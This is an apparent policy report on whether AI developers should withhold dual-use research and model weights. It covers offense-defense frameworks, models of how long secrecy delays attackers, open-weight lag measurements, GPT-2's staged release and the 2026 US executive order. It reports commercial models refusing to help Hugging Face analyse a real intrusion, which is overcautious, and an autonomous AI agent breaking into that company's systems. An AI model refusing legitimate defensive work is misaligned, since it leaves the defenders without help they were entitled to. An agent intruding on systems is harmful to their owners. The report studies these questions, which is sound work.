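The report also recommended borrowing methods from computer security. When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term, and its critics replied with arguments from the same field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned that lessons about software flaws might not carry over to AI.

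### How publication helps attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse the work with how much it helps people trying to stop them. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. A paper that helps misusers more can therefore still be worth publishing.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would get the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it independently or by learning it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Researchers often add that another group would soon publish the same result, as Joliot did about fission in 1939. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this argument, because every group could use it to excuse publishing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

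Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A paper may contain everything they need, or they may still have to find money, equipment and further skills. Some defensive knowledge helps attackers too. For example, the design of a system that detects fake text can show a forger how to evade it.

Publication gives the most help to people who have the skill to apply a result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The range depends on what researchers release. A deep scientific insight mainly helps expert groups that had not quite reached it. Code matters more to less skilled users, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. A developer that publishes the paper but withholds the code and weights will hinder amateurs much more than it hinders a government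 laboratory.

Defenders may also already have the knowledge, or be unable to use it. A warning is valuable when a technology has many hidden weaknesses, but adds nothing if everyone already knows the one obvious way to misuse it. Publication can also help by getting more people to work on a fix, provided that a fix is possible and can reach those who need it. For example, the owner of a website can fix its code for every visitor at once, while faulty locks have to be replaced building by building.

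Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate the problem with a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a repair, but building owners could not fix their locks with a software update.

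The framework is a checklist with no formula for combining the answers. NSABB members disagreed about Fouchier's virus paper partly because they judged such factors differently. But the list makes it harder to argue from one factor alone, for instance that publication is safe because a foreign intelligence service could do the work anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have far less talent and computing power than a state.

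### Why openness may help less in AI than in software

Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks, and the patch usually removes it completely. Many programs install patches automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a software flaw, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. These conditions favour publishing flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

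AI misuse often exploits human habits, which are much harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody would want to eliminate. Researchers can warn the public about fakes, but people who become suspicious of everything may also stop believing true information.

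Some researchers hope to publish a model so that others can build detectors for its output. The team that built Grover, a 2019 system that wrote fake news articles, found that this partly worked. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many new examples. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. To catch the fake chief executive, a company might have had to monitor its calls, pay for a lot of computing power and tolerate false alarms about real people.

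Shevlane and Dafoe also expect publication to add less to AI defences because the defenders are sometimes large technology companies. Facebook employs many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to find a relevant insight themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

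This argument applies better to fake voices and text than to hacking. Software makers can patch the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds, so its discoveries are closer to the computer security case than to the imitated voice. But every organisation that runs the software still has to install the patch. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Publishing one flaw with its patch is also different from publishing a model that can find many more. Defenders can prepare for a flaw they know about, but the model's developer cannot list in advance every flaw its users will discover.

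### The security researchers' case for openness

Cryptographers have distrusted secrecy since at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should stay secure even if the enemy captured its design. Hall, Mundahl and Park defend this tradition in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on this because secrecy gives the owners false confidence and keeps out people who would have found the faults. Programmers call the benefit of outside scrutiny "many eyes", although the security expert Bruce Schneier has noted that it depends on people studying the code and on developers fixing bugs promptly.

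The history of anonymised data supports the case for publishing attacks. Organisations once published sensitive records, including Netflix viewing histories, because they believed that removing names protected the people in them. Critics raised doubts early, but the practice changed only after researchers showed that they could identify individuals. If the researchers had withheld those attacks, more organisations would probably have kept publishing such data.

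Hall, Mundahl and Park describe a broad preference among security researchers for coordinated disclosure, and they do not favour publishing everything at once. On misuse, they compare AI with encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor. Criminals use these tools, but the same functions protect journalists and dissidents, and researchers have to study the tools to limit the harm. They qualify the comparison, saying that the right balance depends on the context and that fears of AI threatening human existence have no parallel in computer security.

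Kerckhoffs was writing about a system that its owner wants to protect. If a developer publishes how a model's safeguards work and fail, outsiders can help strengthen them, as they can with a cipher. Publishing the weights of a hacking model is different because the system that needs protecting is somebody else's network. That network becomes safer only if the people defending it use the model too. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Shevlane and Dafoe cite, made a similar distinction. Outsiders can improve open-source software, but they can teach an army little about the location of its landmines.

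Some defenders use open weights. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the attack records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated. The incident shows that open weights can help in an emergency, but not how often they do, and a commercial provider that had approved Hugging Face's staff in advance might have helped just as well.

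### Marginal risk

Supporters of open models often argue that critics count harms people could cause without those models. Kapoor and colleagues, whose work Commey summarises, argue that the proper measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what substitutes already make possible. If a model can write a convincing scam email but dozens of other free models can too, withholding it will prevent few scams. Kapoor and colleagues also say that open models produce both benefits and harms because users can adapt them to their own purposes and developers can do little to monitor those users.

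OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It first trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with existing open-weight models. Another model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe's advice conflicts with this method. They want researchers to set aside the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature, for the same reason they reject the excuse that someone else will publish. If ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they have added a large one. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next.

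How to estimate the effect of withholding research depends on who is deciding. A single company cannot recall a rival's published weights, so it should take them into account when estimating what its own restraint would achieve. A government that can bind every developer in the country has more reason to consider the combined effect of the whole series of releases, but it still has to allow for developers abroad who will not follow its rules.

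### A model of who is delayed

Commey turns marginal risk into a question about time, asking how long withholding a model delays each group that wants it. His economic model starts with a laboratory that has already built a dual-use system and can release it in four ways:

- controlled access through the laboratory's own service
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release of the weights
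- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

An imaginary planner chooses the option with the greatest social welfare. Social welfare is the benefit from using the system, minus the harm it causes, minus a one-time loss for irreversible consequences, such as copies the laboratory cannot recall. The planner gives less weight to later benefits and harms. Harm rises more than proportionally as attackers' advantage over defenders grows.

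If a laboratory restricts access to a model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals can look for alternatives. They may steal the weights, train their own model on the restricted model's answers (distillation), buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Defenders spread across many organisations also look for alternatives. Opportunistic attackers mostly do not, but there are more of them when access is cheap and easy.

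Commey writes λ for the yearly rate at which a group finds an adequate substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. He assumes that the chance of success is the same at every moment, that each group searches independently, and that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing. The chance that a group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is therefore e^(−λ*t*). At the baseline rates, about 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one after one year. If the released system would give a group a capability worth *q*, release adds an average of *q* × e^(−λ*t*) at year *t*.

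If sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a system gives those adversaries an advantage in access, and releasing one that is equally useful to both sides helps defenders more. This does not prove that release is better, because opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes and gain nearly the full value of *q* from release. Release can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders if the system is much more useful for attack than for defence.

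In a simplified version of the model, broad release becomes better than controlled access once adversaries find substitutes faster than some threshold rate. This threshold does not always exist. Controlled access can be better at any rate if opportunistic misuse is severe or an irreversible loss is large, and broad release can be better even at slow rates if its benefits are large.

Early access for defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the period of early access lasts τ years, the chance of this is

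μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey gives an example in which defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would hardly help.

At the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders 1.72 years of early access, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey cautions against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights was the best policy in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was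 in the highest quarter.

Commey chose the ranges himself rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, the latter almost level with safeguarded open weights. The model is therefore poor evidence for any particular policy, but it is more useful for showing which facts an official would need before claiming that a restriction gains time.

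### An illustrative calculation

The following example applies Commey's formula to invented numbers. Suppose a developer withholds the weights of a hacking model, and three kinds of group want them.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share still without one after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded hacking groups | 3 months | 2% |
| Hospital security teams | 12 months | 37% |
| Amateur criminals | 24 months | 61% |

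Withholding AI research delays the amateurs by two years on average and the well-funded groups by three months. After a year, it makes almost no difference to the strongest attackers, but most of the amateurs and more than a third of the hospitals are still delayed.

Now suppose there are 100 groups of each kind. With the model, a well-funded group causes five units of harm, an amateur group causes one, and a hospital team prevents one. At the end of the year, withholding avoids about 70 units of harm, 61 of them from amateurs, but loses about 37 units of protection. Withholding is better on these assumptions, but if each hospital team prevented two units, release would be slightly better.

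The developer could also keep the weights private and let hospitals use the model through a controlled service. If hospitals got access quickly and the service did not refuse legitimate work, they would lose little protection, and the amateurs would still have to wait. This is the best argument for structured access, although it depends on the developer finding the right defenders and giving them access.

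### How long open models leave the window open

Once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, withholding the original no longer keeps that capability from anyone who can run the new one. Withholding can therefore delay misuse by roughly the time that open-weight models lag behind closed ones, at most.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. When it required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger,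 since closed developers do not always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) examined the hacking ability of two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appeared to be shrinking. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

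| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmarks, Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| 70 hacking tasks, UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| 70 hacking tasks, UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack, UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Combined hacking benchmarks, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

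On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models, which is outside UK AISI's range of four to seven months. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading hacking model of its time. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks because it has only a few such networks.

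UK AISI describes the lag before an equivalent open model appears as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Commey's formula suggests that this time could often be too short. At his baseline rates, selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. They would finish before the open model appeared in about half of cases if the lag were four months, and in about 63% if it were seven. These figures are also illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates.

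Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a new open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries wait about 13 months on average, roughly three times Epoch AI's average lag. If those adversaries can put a new open model to use quickly, the baseline overstates how long withholding delays them.

Neither Epoch AI nor UK AISI measured the effect of secrecy. A Chinese developer may trail an American one because it has fewer advanced chips, less money or less experience, and it might still trail if the American company published every method. Nobody has observed how long the lag would be without secrecy, so we cannot calculate how much secrecy adds to it. The lag might also be longer if closed developers did not sell access to their models, since rivals can train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation.

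The lag also doesn't apply equally to every attacker. A spy agency that steals a closed model's weights does not have to wait for an open model. An amateur may have to wait longer than the lag, because some open models are too large to run on ordinary equipment. Commey reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run it. Other open models are cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that a long attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

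Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. UK AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. All these figures compare finished models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of withholding a paper. A rival might need a year to find a method that it could have reproduced within weeks from a published paper.

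To estimate the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to record when particular attackers and defenders first used a comparable capability and how they obtained it. Commey lists six quantities that remain unmeasured, including the time each side needs and the number of attackers who could act only because a release was public and easy to use. In the invented example above, those attackers accounted for most of the benefit of withholding.

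## What happened when AI developers withheld their own work?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Other researchers knew roughly how it worked and some could afford to rebuild it, so the case is some evidence of what a developer gains by publishing a method and withholding the model. Developers have since withheld safety theory, biological data and models capable of hacking, and have usually decided themselves who may see the withheld work.

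### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could write a page of coherent prose, though OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and phishing emails. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released a model less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

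OpenAI expected other researchers to reproduce its GPT-2 results and wrote that some already could. It said that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and leave time for discussion, but admitted it was not sure the decision was right. In May 2019 it settled on a staged release, which ended on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported.

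| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Published the paper |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Gave partners the two larger models and published samples of output |
| August | 774 million (first given as 762 million) | Published a technical report and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the code and a detector for GPT-2 text |

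OpenAI chose which partners saw the larger models early. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* names four research groups, which studied persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection. In a Cornell University test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute further trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

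These studies showed that people could misuse GPT-2. But in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing this, and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

OpenAI also justified the final release with a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of each model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the full model 6.91. The final release therefore seemed to add little, but most of the gain over the 355-million version came from the 774-million version, which OpenAI had itself released in August. Shevlane and Dafoe identified this problem with judging each publication by what it adds to the last.

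### The Brown University replication

Two master's students at Brown University trained and released their own version of the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They posted the weights after OpenAI released a smaller version in August, by which time OpenAI had withheld the full model for between six and nine months. The cloud computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google provided it.

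The students replaced most of what OpenAI had withheld by using its published paper and another team's code. They adapted the training code of the fake-news model Grover and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers, including Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, chose restraint, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. As with Joliot's fission paper in 1939, one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay. That group, the Brown team, argued that withholding was futile when so many people could build the model, and that defenders needed large language models to detect machine-written text.

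OpenAI's results give that second argument some support, but less than the Brown team hoped. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because false alarms are a serious problem when most text is genuine. It also expected detection to become harder as models grew.

Replication has since become very cheap. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who reported in January 2026 that he could train a GPT-2-grade model in about three hours for $73. Seven years earlier, it cost about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Withholding weights therefore offers less protection as training gets cheaper, even if nobody steals or leaks them.

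### What GPT-2 can and cannot prove

The replication shows that withholding GPT-2 delayed capable outsiders by less than nine months, but not how long it delayed people without $50,000 of computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect published weights to help those people most, but nobody measured how many of them wanted the model.

The absence of visible misuse is harder to interpret, because the delay may have prevented some misuse or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be useful to spammers. OpenAI thought that people would be more likely to misuse text generators once their output became more reliable and coherent, which supports the second explanation. The company also made its report on the day it released the full weights, so the report doesn't cover how people used them afterwards. Nobody released a comparable model immediately in 2019 and counted the harm, so there is no fair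 comparison.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly as practice. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, AI researchers had to create them. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His doubt seems fair for GPT-2 itself, though it is safer to practice on a weak model than on a dangerous one.

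Later developers found that a staged release depends on keeping the withheld part secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

A developer that picks its own testers also has power over what they report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model first. OpenAI's partners did publish worrying findings about GPT-2, so there is no sign that this fear stopped them, but they needed OpenAI's consent for access.

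### Six recommendations and what conferences adopted

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) drew on the GPT-2 case and two years of meetings with researchers. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Individual researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it took.
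- They should also make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early, while a team can still change its plans.
- Leaders should commend researchers who point out harms, so that speaking up does not damage a career.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
- They should set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish as written.

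Only the last of these directly concerns withholding. The separate reviewers would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by removing a section, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. Partnership on AI warned them not to judge a paper mainly by the harms its authors had listed, since authors would then leave out the worst ones. It also recognised that a frank list of harms could give criminals ideas, and suggested that journals print a shortened version.

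NeurIPS had already adopted part of this programme. In 2020 it required a "broader impact statement", which did not count towards the page limit, and for 2021 it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, ethics and effects on society. Both measures make authors think about misuse but do not keep papers secret. Partnership on AI noted that few other conferences yet required such reporting, and that AI researchers often publish without peer review. OpenAI, for example, had announced GPT-2 on its own website, where no conference could have delayed it.

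Partnership on AI acknowledged that reviewers were already overworked and often lacked the expertise to judge harm. It also acknowledged that researchers might treat the questions as a formality, or believe after answering them that they had found every danger. It suggested an advisory body like the NSABB and a scale of risk levels like those for biology laboratories, but it did not claim that AI researchers agreed on what would count as high risk. Without such agreement, two conferences could reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

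### MIRI's secret safety research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, withheld theoretical work that was meant to make AI safe. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that, contrary to usual scientific practice, the institute would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

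MIRI worried that its ideas would help other researchers build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. It could not tell in advance whether a particular insight would do this, and it thought that finding out could take years. It illustrated this uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them any faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory doesn't by itself enable a computer to recognise a cat, but researchers relied on it to develop machine learning.

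MIRI's policy also had purposes that had little to do with danger. Its researchers said that when they expected to publish, they held back from promising lines of thought because they had not yet worked out where the ideas might lead. They said they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. MIRI also believed that its early ideas were too confused to be useful to outsiders, and that explaining them would take time away from research.

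The institute itself said that it expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, reduce feedback from outside scientists, and leave it fewer chances to help people working on the same problems. It expected to face most of these drawbacks in full, but judged them worth accepting because it believed that secrecy would speed up its work.

Critics in the same research community thought the main danger was the loss of outside feedback. A talented group working alone can spend years on an idea that an outsider would have recognised as a dead end. Donors also could not tell valuable secret work from no work, and trusting anyone who claimed secrecy would attract frauds. Some defenders replied that few outsiders had checked MIRI's work closely when it was public, and that donors could still judge the institute by what it did publish.

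Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the secret project its director, Nate Soares, had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project. MIRI had continued to publish some other work, including two new mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents. According to MIRI (2024), it began scaling back its technical safety research in late 2020 and turned to public communication and governance in 2023.

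Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious theoretical projects often fail in public too, and MIRI had chosen a speculative approach. But it is hard to tell, because outsiders cannot read the withheld work and look for the mistake, which other researchers may repeat. MIRI may still have been right to withhold the work, even though the project failed, if it contained a useful insight into building powerful AI. Otherwise, the secrecy had little safety benefit to make up for these drawbacks.

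### Tiered access to protein-design data

A study in *Science* shows how authors can publish a finding while an outside body controls its dangerous details. In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported that AI tools for designing proteins could weaken the checks that DNA manufacturers run on customers' orders to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon. Before publishing, the team worked with suppliers of the checking software to improve it.

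*Science* published the paper, but the authors placed their sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Scientists who want the material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is tiered by how dangerous it could be, and successful applicants sign a use agreement that requires confidentiality.

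The arrangement also provides for the restrictions to be lifted when the danger subsides, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the service. In 2012, the NSABB had no comparable organisation to distribute the bird flu details.

The arrangement also separates the authors from the people who decide on access, much as a staged release board would. A rival of Microsoft can apply without asking Microsoft. The separation is incomplete because Microsoft funds the service, but an endowment gives the company less influence than a yearly grant would. But IBBIS judges only requests for one set of files, and reviewing everyone who wants to use a popular AI model would take a much larger staff. Files that an approved scientist has downloaded are also harder to control than a service that its owner can switch off.

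### Who got the hacking models of 2026

Anthropic itself chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview when it restricted the model in April 2026. It gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic also gave access to other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

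The criterion sensibly favours organisations that can write fixes, but it neglects those that have to install them, such as hospitals and water companies. It also left out CISA at first.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for defenders whose legitimate security work might otherwise trigger a model's safeguards. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Checking identity makes it easier to trace and exclude someone who misuses a model, but a criminal may have genuine identity documents and a plausible job, so OpenAI also had to judge what applicants wanted to do.

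OpenAI combined the two approaches with GPT-6 Astra by selling the model to ordinary customers but reserving its strongest hacking functions for trusted testers. This preserves more of the model's general usefulness than keeping the whole model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It requires safeguards that reliably distinguish dangerous hacking requests from ordinary programming, because a customer who gets around them has the same model as the testers.

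In all three cases the developer set the terms, although by then the US government was also seeking a say in choosing trusted partners. A security team that either company turned away had no independent body to appeal to, unlike a scientist whose request IBBIS handles separately from the authors. The companies would reasonably object that they are responsible for what their models do and can see suspicious use that an outside committee would miss. They could still let an outside reviewer hear appeals while keeping the power to suspend a user in an emergency.

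### Security or commercial advantage?

Partnership on AI acknowledged in 2021 that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company left data or code out of a paper for security or commercial reasons. The commercial explanation is fairly weak for GPT-2, because OpenAI publicly released the full weights within nine months, though it may have gained publicity from calling the model dangerous.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, is a better example of the commercial motive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that the laboratory had tightened its review of papers. It held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. The researchers said the laboratory was reluctant to help competitors or to make Google's Gemini models look bad.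 One of them could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design used in GPT-2 and most later language models.

The six-month delay is better explained by commercial advantage than by security, because a fixed delay gives the company a head start on every paper, while the time needed to repair a dangerous flaw varies. A reluctance to publish poor Gemini results suggests concern for reputation. The newspaper also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the laboratory replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and regularly publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The sources were anonymous and outsiders cannot read the blocked papers, so the dispute remains unresolved.

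The evidence on why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview is mixed. Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which both develop competing models, and it probably would not have done so if it mainly feared its rivals. But those partners could use the model without seeing its weights or training method, so Anthropic kept its most valuable secrets. Google and Amazon are also investors in Anthropic. The partners include many organisations that a neutral committee would probably have chosen and many that Anthropic would want as customers.

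A developer's whole record of delayed papers, sorted by who would want each one, would be better evidence. If the developer regularly delayed papers on cheaper training but published working attacks on old hospital software, security would be a poor explanation of its policy. The reverse pattern would support that explanation.

When a developer releases withheld work also helps show why it was withheld. A developer concerned about security should be able to say in advance what would allow release, such as most users having installed a fix, and should release the work once that happens. If it waits until its next product is on sale, the reason is more likely commercial. This test works less well for a model such as Mythos Preview, because it can keep finding new flaws.

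Internal records would be better evidence than public statements because they could show whether security staff or product managers asked for a delay, what reason they gave at the time, and whether anyone overruled them. Partnership on AI suggested that authors disclose corporate edits to their papers, though it did not know how to enforce this. An outside auditor bound to confidentiality could read a random sample of the withheld papers and publish only the number in each category. For restricted models, the auditor could compare the applicants a developer accepted with those it refused. If the developer turned away qualified defenders who worked for its competitors and accepted less qualified customers, its security criteria would not explain the choice.

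## How did the US government gain a say over model releases in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic decided on its own to keep Mythos Preview from general release. By late June, OpenAI was giving the government the names of the companies allowed to use its newest model. Officials gained their influence through an executive order, an export control letter and private requests. Congress passed no law on the subject during that time.

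### The cancelled signing

President Trump returned to office promising to free AI companies from government constraints. Fifteen months later, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models after Mythos Preview alarmed officials, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly said that people in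 the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing.

Trump's allies disagreed about the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a group that wanted it signed. Days earlier, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged the president to go further and make testing mandatory.

A leaked draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its release. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft very mild, but they took the objections to it seriously. A company that took part would release its model later than a rival that did not. Testers might also struggle to keep up, since developers had recently released six models within three months. Officials who helped choose which companies got early access could favour some over others. Frazier and Rozenshtein still preferred the order to no order,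 because they expected the government to seek access anyway, in private and on terms that varied from case to case.

### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary review scheme. The agencies set the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. NIST, the civilian standards agency that houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

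The text in the Federal Register lets a developer do three things under the scheme:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to select those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure

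The 30 days end before the trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before everyone else. A model could therefore be released to the public well over a month after the government's review begins.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, including for developing and distributing models. But this disclaimer limits only section 3. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a model, and it did so ten days later.

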